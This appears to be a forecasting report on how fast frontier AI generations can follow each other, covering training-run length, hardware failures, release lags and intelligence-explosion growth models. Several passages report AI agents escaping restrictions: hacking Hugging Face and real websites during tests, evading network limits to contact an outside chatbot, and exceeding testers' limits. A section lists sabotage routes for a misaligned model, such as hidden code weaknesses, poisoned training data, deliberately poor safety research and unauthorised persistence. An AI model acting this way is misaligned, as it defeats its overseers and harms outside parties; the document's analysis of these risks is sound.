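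(1 + s/(b + h)) × h × L + (s × b)/(b + h)² × (e^((b + h)L) − 1) = 1

This equation has to be solved numerically. Epoch AI's 2025 update mostly disregarded budgets, because companies can add chips during a run. The 2026 case shows that budgets still matter when the recipe is fixed. With the 2025 rates for chips and algorithms and the 2022 rate for budgets, the equation gives about 6.6 months. This is a new calculation, and Epoch AI's own estimate remains 8.6 months.

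Runs much shorter than the limit lose relatively little effective compute. If the deadline is fixed, a run half the optimal length achieves 82% of the optimal run's effective compute. A three-month run achieves about two-thirds as much as an 8.6-month run and leaves the chips free for experiments for more than five months before it starts.

### Objections to the formula

Real developers don't behave as the formula assumes. New generations of chips arrive every year or two, so a company that delays a three-month run by a month will usually train on the same chips. Companies also keep using old chips. Epoch AI found that developers were still training frontier models on five chip designs since Nvidia's V100 a median of 3.9 years after release. Critics who compared the formula with 95 past training runs found that the average run used chips about two and a half years old. They also found no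 sign that developers who accepted shorter runs got more cost-effective chips.

Another objection is that chips remain useful after a run ends. A company can train the next model on them or use them to serve customers, so buying them late wastes less money than the formula assumes. The formula does not work for renters, because a company that rents a small part of a cloud provider's capacity does best by waiting until just before the deadline and then training briefly on a huge number of chips. Sevilla and colleagues accept this, but say that their formula is for the largest runs.

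The main defence of the formula is that many companies start runs at different times, so the company whose run is closest to the best length should end up with the most compute-heavy model, even if nobody planned it. But the largest models took about three months to train, rather than the six to nine this argument implies, and differences in cluster size easily outweighed differences in run length. The formula therefore works better as an upper limit on run length than as a prediction. Its defenders now mostly use it that way, and accept that companies weigh what further training would add against the disadvantages of releasing later.

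The ceiling has exceptions. In Epoch AI's list, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained for 296 days, and DreamerV3, which learned many games, trained for 272 days. Neither was a language model, and the longest run for a language model in the list is Falcon-180B's, at 180 days.

### Run length if AI speeds up the research

If AI systems did most of the research, algorithms would improve faster and the best run length would fall. The next table extends the formulas to that case, with software improving at 2, 5 and 10 times its 2025 rate and chips still improving 1.35-fold a year. Neither Sevilla and colleagues nor Epoch AI calculated this case. The last column uses the May 2026 equation, with budgets growing at the 2022 rate.

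| Pace of software progress | Gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | Best length, chips fixed | Best length, chips added during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 rate | 3-fold | 8.6 months | 6.6 months |
| 2 times | 9-fold | 4.8 months | 4.1 months |
| 5 times | 243-fold | 2.1 months | 1.9 months |
| 10 times | 59,049-fold | 1.1 months | 1.0 month |

A 59,049-fold gain in a year is hard to believe, but a one-month run needs that pace for only a month, in which algorithms would improve 2.5-fold. Eth and Davidson roughly guess that full automation would double software efficiency every month or two, which gives a best run length of 1.4 to 2.7 months.

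Frontier runs already take about three months, so a moderate speed-up in software progress would give companies no reason to shorten them. In the simple version of the formula, the best run length doesn't fall to three months until software progress reaches about 3.4 times its 2025 pace. Some of the earlier objections matter less at higher speeds. For example, at ten times the 2025 pace, chips contribute only 0.3 to a total growth rate of 11.3, so it hardly matters whether they improve smoothly or in jumps.

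The formula depends on the recipe being fixed at the start, but in practice developers change parts of it during the run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining in up to five stages, with changes to the data mixture and the code along the way. In three months, ByteDance's engineers stopped jobs 9,582 times to adjust code or data, which was 17% of all recorded interruptions. One job on 1,000 GPUs restarted 28 times in 10 days, partly for such changes, and used its chips better as the engineers tuned the code. So a company can speed up the code, improve the data mixture and adjust training settings midway through a run. Changing the network's architecture is much harder, because the existing weights were trained for the old one.

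A small extension of the formula shows how much this matters. Let m be the growth rate of gains that a company can add during a run, and f the growth rate of everything that needs a fresh start, including better chips. The best length becomes:

L = ln(1 + m/f) / m

If a company could add half of all software gains to a training run already under way, the best run length would rise from 8.6 to 10.9 months at the 2025 pace of software progress, and from 1.1 to 1.5 months at ten times that pace. If it could add nine-tenths of them, the best length at the faster pace would be 2.5 months. Fast software progress therefore favours short runs unless developers can add nearly every improvement midway. This also affects whether retraining would slow an intelligence explosion.

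Patching a system during training can take more training than starting over and still produce a weaker system, as happened with OpenAI Five. OpenAI's engineers kept changing its design during its long training. When they later trained a new version from scratch with the final design, it needed about a fifth as much training and won 98% of its games against the old one.

### Hardware failures

In the basic formula, using five times as many chips cuts a training run to a fifth of the time. Real clusters fall short of this, partly because failures are more frequent in larger clusters. In ordinary training, all the GPUs work in lockstep, so one failure stops the whole job. Engineers regularly save a copy of the half-trained model, called a checkpoint, and restart from the latest one after a failure. *MoFa* reports that Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every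 three hours. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the chance of a failure within three hours at 91% for a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs, counting only GPU failures.

Good engineering keeps lost time small at that size. Wan and colleagues report that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time training. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 95% to 97% for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, however, they found a failure every 18 minutes and needed about 10 minutes to restart, which left 44% of the time for training.

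Their solution divides the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each with its own full copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its group stops. That group then collects the current state of the model from the other groups and rejoins. This cut the stall per failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time to 80%. The next table shows the effect on a run that would take 90 days on the smaller cluster, if nothing else changes.

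| Cluster | Effective training time | Equivalent in GPUs that never stop | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 GPUs | 96% | 31,000 | 90 days |
| 100,000 GPUs, ordinary recovery | 44% | 44,000 | 63 days |
| 100,000 GPUs, new method | 80% | 80,000 | 35 days |

With ordinary recovery, tripling the GPUs shortens the run by less than a third. This result depends heavily on the failure rate, and a failure every 18 minutes is much more frequent than Meta's smaller job would suggest. That job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs, with eight to a server, would fail about every 50 minutes, and ordinary recovery would leave 80% of the time for training. Meta's team also used only 256 GPUs to test how the new method affects the finished model, and extrapolated from there.

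Some failures are hard to notice. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta blamed it for six interruptions in the 54 days of Llama 3 training, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines, and some investigations took several days. In one case, they identified the machine responsible from 32 faulty numbers out of two trillion.

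AI systems could take over much of this diagnostic work, but the time they could save is limited. A run that already spends 96% of its time training could be shortened by at most 4%, or less than four days in 90. If a run trains only 80% of the time, a company could speed it up at most 1.25-fold, and it could make that gain only once. AI could also help choose among recovery methods, which, according to *FailBench* (2026), no published study has compared on the same cluster under the same failures.

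### Limits on adding more chips

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text, combine their results and update the model. At the scale Meta tested, a normal step took about 20 seconds, so a 90-day run fits about 390,000 steps. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so they can't run at the same time. To train the same model in 9 days, a company would have to make each step ten times faster or get the same learning from a tenth as many steps.

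Training on bigger batches of text allows fewer steps, up to a point. More chips can process more text per step, and the larger sample gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the model. Beyond some batch size, the extra text adds little accuracy and the model needs nearly as many steps as before, so more chips increase the total computation without shortening the run much. Larger models and harder tasks generally benefit from bigger batches, so this limit may loosen as models grow.

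Making training steps faster depends on communication between processors. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) reports about 90% efficiency when one run was expanded from 384 to 12,288 processors, so 32 times the hardware did about 29 times the work. This measures processing speed, not how much the model learns from each step. The test also used a machine much smaller than the largest clusters and trained the model on only 100 billion pieces of text.

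Communication between GPUs slows with distance. A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs has to span several buildings, and in Meta's network, the delay between GPUs in different buildings is 30 times the delay within a rack. Meta therefore keeps each full copy of the model inside one building, where its GPUs exchange data constantly, and sends only the combined results of each step between buildings. The same design allows training over longer distances. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that Google and OpenAI trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across several clusters. Spreading a run out lets a company use chips it already has in different places, but makes training somewhat slower.

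Starting a large job also takes time, because the GPUs must first open connections to one another. *FFTrainer* cites 1,000 seconds for 2,048 GPUs. Meta's customised software took 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 for 98,000. The gap suggests that better code can remove some of this delay, although Meta's startup time still grew with the number of GPUs.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder than pretraining to speed up with more chips. The model has to attempt tasks (the attempts are called rollouts or episodes), and a grader has to score them, before the algorithm can update the model. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning was the most compute-intensive part of its process, because every step also had to generate several answers to each question. That experiment used small models on four GPUs. For larger runs, Denain and Wu assume that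 reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Their main text gives 5% to 20% utilisation and their appendix only 1% to 10%, so a FLOP of reinforcement learning can take many times as long as a FLOP of pretraining on the same hardware.

The length of an episode could matter even more. Suppose each episode is a software project that takes the model 10 hours, and training needs 200 updates in a row. If each update needs episodes from the latest version of the model, the run takes 2,000 hours, or 83 days. A company with ten times the chips could run ten times as many episodes at once, but each would still take 10 hours. This limit becomes more important as companies train models on longer tasks.

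Developers can reduce the delay from long episodes in several ways. They can start new episodes before an update finishes, using a slightly older version of the model. They can also divide long tasks into shorter ones, or run the model on faster hardware to finish each episode sooner. Each of these has drawbacks. Attempts by an older version teach the current one less, and a model trained only on pieces of projects may be poor at whole ones. Frontier companies publish too little about the length of their episodes for outsiders to tell how much it slows their runs now. If episode length becomes the main constraint, faster research would shorten pretraining but leave most of post-training as slow as before.

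### Building bigger clusters

Companies can still shorten a run within these limits by adding chips, but they have to get the chips first. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long getting them takes at different levels of spending.

| Main constraint | Company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
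| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On these estimates, each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time. The figures are rough, and individual projects vary widely. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion has a lead time of four to five years. Epoch AI expects lead times to slow the growth of a company's total compute before they slow the growth of its training runs, because the company can give a larger share of its chips to training for a year or two, leaving fewer for experiments.

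The slowdown would matter more if runs stopped getting longer. Epoch AI credits longer runs with about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2020. Calculated from growth rates alone, the share is closer to a fifth, since compute grew 4.8-fold a year and run length 1.4-fold. Without longer runs, a company would need more chips to sustain the same growth in compute. The computing power used for frontier runs is already growing about 2.4-fold a year, slightly faster than the world's stock of Nvidia chips.

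At 2.4-fold growth a year, the company in the first example would need nearly two years to go from 200,000 chips to the equivalent of a million, which would cut its run from 165 days to 33. Over the same period, algorithms that improved threefold a year would reduce the FLOP it needed about 7.5-fold, so its original 200,000 chips could train an equally capable model in about 22 days. If AI quadrupled the pace of software progress, the same reduction would take less than six months. Epoch AI thinks AI and robots might also speed up construction, but calls this very speculative. An AI company whose research suddenly sped up would therefore have to shorten its runs mostly through better algorithms, on chips it had ordered long before.

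## Time from the end of training to release

Epoch AI notes that models are often released weeks or months after their training ends, so it treats a model's publication date as only a loose upper limit on when training ended. In 2026 this lag varied widely between models, because companies held some back and kept others for internal use.

### What fills the gap

If time to release is counted from the end of pretraining, it includes post-training, which took about 10 days for the small model EngGPT2 and probably takes much longer at frontier companies. Testing follows or overlaps with post-training. Companies describe their tests in a system card, a document released with the model that covers its abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude 4, published in May 2025, is more than 120 pages long. The section on autonomy alone covers two suites of AI research tasks, such as training a language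 model, writing a compiler and teaching a four-legged robot to move. Other sections cover biology and hacking, with separate tests for attacks on websites, encryption and networks.

A company can run most of these tests automatically, many at a time. Work that needs people takes longer. In expert red teaming, for example, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and then judge how useful it was. Faster computers don't speed up this work much, and companies may come to depend on it more. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its most concrete task-based tests have begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer register improvements. A company whose tests saturate has to write harder ones or rely on slower evidence, such as staff surveys.

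Some companies also let outsiders test a model before release. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its November 2025 launch, according to METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025). METR dates the summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26 June 2026, 13 days before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI must therefore have had a version ready for testing at least 13 days before release, plus the time METR's evaluation took.

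The company also has to build safeguards against misuse and find enough chips to serve the model. Chip supply matters most for large models. If a new model needs five times as much computation per answer as the old one, the chips that served a million customers can serve only 200,000 at the same level of use. The company can raise the price, limit access, or wait until it has more chips or more efficient software.

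Commercial timing is harder to observe. A company may delay a launch to fit its product schedule, or bring it forward in response to a rival's release. It may also hold a model back because competitors could study its answers and train on them. The effect of these decisions varies, so the lag could be days for one model and months for the next even if testing always took the same time.

### Which date counts as the end of training

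Suppose a company finishes pretraining on 1 March and reinforcement learning on 1 May, and releases the model on 1 June. The lag is three months if measured from the end of pretraining, and one month if measured from the end of reinforcement learning. The company then trains the same base model further and releases a better version on 1 August, five months after pretraining ended but perhaps only two weeks after the last training update.

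In practice, the end of training can mean the end of pretraining or the end of post-training. OpenAI said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, but it then spent months adjusting the model's behaviour before launch, so that date precedes much of what people now call post-training. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model and released R1 25 days after V3. R1's lag from the end of pretraining was therefore 25 days longer, because DeepSeek trained it further rather than holding it back.

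Testing a model before release is harder if the company never stops training it. The fictional Agent-2 in *AI 2027* gets new weights every day. If a full set of tests took two weeks, the version tested would be 14 updates old by the time evaluators finished. The company would have to either approve the training process and test only occasional snapshots, or freeze a version for release while it kept training the internal one. Only the second option would produce a measurable release lag.

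### The dates that companies have disclosed

Companies rarely publish the date a training run ended. The first two rows of this table are based on public statements from OpenAI and from Elon Musk, who runs xAI. The other rows come from The Indian Express's report on METR's investigation of Anthropic.

| Model | Training ended | Release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 days |
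| Grok 3 | Early January 2025 (pretraining) | 17 February 2025 | About 45 days |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 | None by 5 November 2026 | At least 97 days |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | August to September 2026 | None by 5 November 2026 | At least 36 days |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | September to October 2026 | None by 5 November 2026 | At least 5 days |

The minimum lags for the Anthropic models run from the last day of each reported period. Labels such as "Model 2" are the ones Anthropic gave METR, and they differ from the company's own codenames. METR also learned of a 2022 model that Anthropic has never released, so the company has held models back for about as long as it has had products.

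Going by the three 2026 dates, Anthropic finished a training run about every five and a half weeks, if each run ended in the middle of its reported period. The periods are wide enough that the average gap could be anywhere from about 16 days to two months. Anthropic's public releases within a single model line came 6 to 12 weeks apart in 2026, so its internal models probably followed one another somewhat faster.

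Even that count leaves out some of the models Anthropic was training. While these three models stayed inside the company, it released Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which must be separate models because METR still counted the three internal ones as unreleased in November. If each internal model took the three months that the largest pretraining runs usually take, two or three runs must have been under way at any time. A simpler explanation is that some of the models came from further post-training on a shared base. In that case, the dates show how often Anthropic improves a model but are little evidence of how often it pretrains one.

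Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days after METR's report. It may have been Model 3, Model 4, or a later version of one of them. If it was Model 3, its release came 40 to 100 days after the end of training, and if it was Model 4, 9 to 69 days after.

### Releases held back in 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. Ordinary customers got a model of the same class on 9 June, when Fable 5 came out with stronger safeguards. They waited about two months, though Fable 5 was also a newer model. Anyone measuring release intervals has to choose which date starts the Mythos generation, and the two dates are roughly a normal release interval apart.

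In July, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. On 18 August, the company announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol. If the pause delayed Astra by the full two weeks, the interval would otherwise have been six weeks. Any delay from the longer hold would affect a later model.

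The second pause was broader. OpenAI said that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would not resume until it was confident in new safeguards, and it gave no date. It kept releasing smaller models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, in the meantime.

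OpenAI also cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within the limits its testers had set. The next public Astra, GPT-6.2, arrived on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. An October release would have come 28 to 58 days after GPT-6 Astra, so the cancellation added 17 to 47 days to the wait. The September pause may account for part of that delay, so adding the two delays together could count some days twice.

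### Using a model before releasing it

Pauses and cancelled releases affect automated research differently. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra kept the model from customers, but did not by itself stop OpenAI's researchers from applying what they had learned from it or using it where they thought it safe. The September pause covered tool use by OpenAI's most capable models. Models do research by using tools, so the pause could also slow work on the next generation.

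A company's researchers can start using a model before its release, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview. Serving a few thousand employees takes far fewer chips than serving millions of customers, so staff can get a model long before the company could offer it to the public. The company can also accept faults that would annoy customers, since its engineers know what the model gets wrong.

thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses Anthropic's August 2026 report, which covers events up to 15 July and describes two internal models. Anthropic did not expect to deploy Model 1 widely, even inside the company. It reserved Model 2 for internal use and described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest model on sale. Model 2 and Mythos 5 were only 1.5 points apart on Anthropic's capability index, a gap thezvi puts at about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can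 substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

thezvi guesses that Anthropic specialised Model 2 for internal work and didn't bother with the general skills that customers want. It may also have thought the model too dangerous to sell, or worried that selling it would speed up its rivals. The first explanation matters most for forecasts. If companies train some models mainly to do research, the public models will become a poorer guide to how fast the research is going, and an index built from general benchmarks will miss part of the gain.

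This Model 2 is probably the one on METR's list, since METR reviewed the risk report as part of the same investigation. If it is, its training must have ended in the first half of July, and by 5 November it had been inside Anthropic for at least 113 days. In that case, Anthropic either was able to judge its value for internal use within about two weeks of the end of training or tested it before training finished. Either way, Anthropic's researchers got the model much sooner than any customer could have.

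### Checks before internal use

The argument so far assumes that staff can start using a model almost at once, but this is unsafe if the model itself is a danger to the company. Anthropic's risk report lists eight ways in which a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its makers would reject, could do catastrophic harm, and most of them don't require customers to have access to it. A model used only inside the company could put hidden weaknesses in its code, corrupt the data used to train later models, deliberately do poor safety research, or keep running somewhere without permission. These risks grow as the model does more of the research, because it writes more of the code and chooses more of the data used to build its successor.

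Testing also carries risks. thezvi points to an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic found out only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. A company that took such incidents seriously would secure its test systems before running a new model on them, which would delay internal use as much as public release.

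How much this delay would slow AI-driven research depends on how long the other steps take. In the invented schedule from the first section, each model takes six months of research and four months of training, and it can help build the next model only after its training ends. The next table adds a 30-day check before anyone inside the company can use the new model.

| Situation | Research on the recipe | Training | Loop without a check | Loop with a 30-day check | Increase |
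|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | 180 days | 120 days | 300 days | 330 days | 10% |
| Research ten times faster | 18 days | 120 days | 138 days | 168 days | 22% |
| Research ten times faster, one-month runs | 18 days | 30 days | 48 days | 78 days | 63% |

If research and training both got much shorter, a check that adds little to the time between model generations today would become one of the largest parts of it. Competitive pressure to shorten or skip the check would therefore grow. AI could do some of the checking, but a company worried that its models might sabotage safety work can't simply hand that work to them.

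A company could shorten this delay by testing unfinished versions during training, or by giving the model to a few closely watched researchers first. thezvi thinks a small internal trial is useful if someone monitors it properly. A company could also put more effort into monitoring systems that work for every model, so that it would not need to repeat all of the work each time. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Repeating that exercise for each new model would add three weeks to every generation, but the improvements it produces should carry over to later models.

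It is also unclear whether the checks would work. thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed one of a company's risk thresholds but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it, though he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. An outside review can also come too late to hold back a model's internal use, because its successors may already be trained. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that view 113 days after the cut-off date. By then, on the dates above, Anthropic had finished training two more models.

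### What outsiders learn about internal models

Most disclosure rules apply only once a model is released. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish a report when they offer a new frontier model to others. For models they use only internally, developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, by default every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. State officials may therefore know about a model months before the public does, and the public may never learn of it.

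Voluntary reports reveal more. Without Anthropic's risk report, outsiders would not have known in August that Model 2 existed. But the company published its first two risk reports of 2026 in February and August. If it finishes a training run about every five and a half weeks, it could complete four or five models between reports. The August report was also a month out of date when it appeared, so the training of Model 3 could have ended by then.

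Outside evaluators have begun to assess companies as a whole instead of waiting for a launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the reasoning those models write out before answering. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, regardless of what each company was releasing. Reviews on a fixed schedule can cover models that will never have a system card, and they do not delay launches.

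Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had removed details from METR's November report partly for commercial reasons and partly because explaining the speed-up could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Publishing only the dates on which training runs ended would carry much less risk of helping others go faster than publishing a detailed account of training methods.

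Without such a list, the models with known dates are an unrepresentative sample. Companies have reasons to publicise some lags and hide others. For instance, OpenAI's long wait before releasing GPT-4 made the company look careful, and an unusually short wait could make a company look reckless. An average over released models would also leave out models that companies never released, such as Anthropic's Model 2, so it would understate how long a strong model can stay inside a company.

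The delay before release also distorts the apparent rate of progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast as before rests partly on unreleased models. In thezvi's view, these models rule out the possibility that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, which one could still argue from the public models alone.

A final bias affects any table of recent lags, even if every entry is accurate. On 5 November, a table of released models could include one whose training ended on 5 October only if its lag was a month or less, because models with longer lags would still be unreleased. The newest entries will therefore always have short lags, and plotting lags by the date training ended could show them shrinking when nothing had changed. Avoiding this requires keeping unreleased models in the table, with their wait so far as a minimum lag, and updating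 the older entries as more models are released.

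## Growth models in which the intervals shrink

Training time and release lag determine how long a company waits for a model once it has a recipe. The argument that generations could still follow one another faster and faster concerns the research behind the recipe. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design something better than itself, and there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

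Good gave no timetable, but Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, worked one out in a 1985 paper on the time scale of artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, stated it briefly in a 1996 essay, and the philosopher David Chalmers analysed it in 2010 as the "speed explosion". Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years. Then programs as able as the engineers take over, running on the computers they improve. Their first doubling still takes two years. After that they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. The doublings after the first add up to two years, so an unlimited number fit within four years of the programs taking over.

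In general, if the first interval lasts T and each interval is q times as long as the one before, the total is:

T + qT + q²T + … = T / (1 − q), if q is below 1

If the first interval lasts T and each later interval is q times as long as the one before, all the intervals together last 2T when q is 0.5, 10T when q is 0.9, and 100T when q is 0.99. When q is 1 or more, the total is infinite. Two forecasters who put q at 0.9 and 1.1 would disagree only modestly about the next interval, but the first expects the whole sequence to finish within 10T, while the second expects every interval to be longer than the last. Since no real company can produce infinitely many generations, a finite total is best read as a date by which q must have risen.

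Good's argument does not determine q. Chalmers pointed out that it needs a further premise, which he called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good's sentence and object that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that an explosion might last months or years, or days or seconds, a range too wide for forecasting an interval.

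### Harder problems and more researchers

The computers in the speed explosion need new chips, and chip factories take years to build. In recent models, researchers therefore mostly hold hardware fixed and ask whether software could improve fast enough by itself. Eth and Davidson illustrate the question with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. The ideas in two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such AIs, which together write two papers a month. Whether the next doubling comes sooner depends on how many papers it requires.

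| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed (hard case) | Months taken | Papers needed (easy case) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the hard case, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last but the workforce only doubles, so each interval is 1.5 times as long as the one before. In the easy case, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers, so each interval is 0.75 times as long as the one before (q = 0.75), and the infinite sequence of doublings ends after eight months. If the number of papers needed exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months.

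Economists write the same idea with a single parameter, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Let S be the level of software and K all the research done so far, both set to 1 on the day AI takes over the research:

S = K^r

Research now comes from AIs running on fixed hardware, so the amount done per day is proportional to S. Choosing the unit of time to suit:

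dK/dt = S

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives the growth rate of software:

(dS/dt) / S = r × K^(r − 1) = r × S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and software grows faster the better it gets. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows. To find N, the number of software doublings before the growth rate itself doubles, set 2^(N(1 − 1/r)) equal to 2, which gives:

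N = r / (r − 1)

If a generation is a tenfold gain in software, each interval is 10^(−1/N) times the previous one. For r = 1.25, N is 5, so each interval is 0.63 times the previous one. The table starts every case with an interval of 100 days.

| r | N | Each interval as a multiple of the last | First four intervals, in days | All intervals together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.32 | 100, 32, 10, 3 | 146 days |
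| 1.25 | 5 | 0.63 | 100, 63, 40, 25 | 271 days |
| 1.1 | 11 | 0.81 | 100, 81, 66, 53 | 529 days |
| 1 | – | 1 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | No limit |
| 0.8 | – | 1.78 | 100, 178, 316, 562 | No limit |

The size of a generation affects the ratio between successive intervals but not the end date. If a generation is only a doubling, N = 5 makes each interval 0.87 of the last, and there are more intervals, but the sequence ends on the same day. Two forecasters using the same model will therefore report different rates of shrinkage if they define generations differently, and the one who counts bigger generations will report the steeper rate.

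Software can improve quickly for a while even if r is low. Eth and Davidson suppose that software doubles in a month when AI first takes over. With r at 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold within a year, roughly the recent yearly gain from better software and more hardware combined. If each generation is a tenfold improvement, the first takes about five months and the second about thirteen. With r at 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the first generation takes nine weeks and the second takes two. An outsider who saw only the first generation arrive early could not tell whether the next would take more or less time.

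### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does most of the research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the human research effort behind it grew. The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Using the number of researchers as the measure of effort, it put r at 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. That range includes values below and above 1, so even in the best-studied case it is uncertain whether progress would accelerate. Eth and Davidson add that the true range is wider, since a count of researchers doesn't measure their ability.

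| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Learning from trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

These are all Epoch AI's figures. Eth and Davidson also make a very rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, based on efficiency gains of 28% a year and growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. For language models they had only Epoch AI's preliminary internal analysis, which suggested a value at least as high as for image recognition. After allowing for better post-training and for new abilities that efficiency figures miss, they guess that r is currently between 1 and 4. That range is still below the value of about 7 that Davidson earlier estimated for computer hardware.

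In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from the same 1.4 and adjust it step by step for conditions after automation.

| Adjustment | Running estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, training efficiency | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models (doubled) | 2.8 |
| Post-training improvements add to this (× 1.45) | 4 |
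| Chips for experiments stop growing in number | 3 |
| No new scale of hardware to invent algorithms for (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are larger than the gap between the final figure and 1. The doubling in the second row, for example, is a compromise between experiments on small models, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 gives an r of about 1.0, at which the intervals stay the same length, and using 2.5 gives an r of 1.5. Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty by using a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a probability of just under 60% that progress accelerates at all.

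### Whether research can outrun its chips

Two of the downward steps concern chips. All the historical data come from years when researchers' computing power grew every year, so the better algorithms may have come from the extra experiments this allowed rather than from the extra people. When AI takes over the research, labour multiplies without a similar increase in chips.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let experiments use less computation. If researchers could train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. AI researchers with plenty of time could also catch bugs before a run starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as its result is clear. They could move to work that needs little computation, such as prompting and scaffolding. Eth and Davidson don't think these replies remove the problem,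 so they reduce their range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

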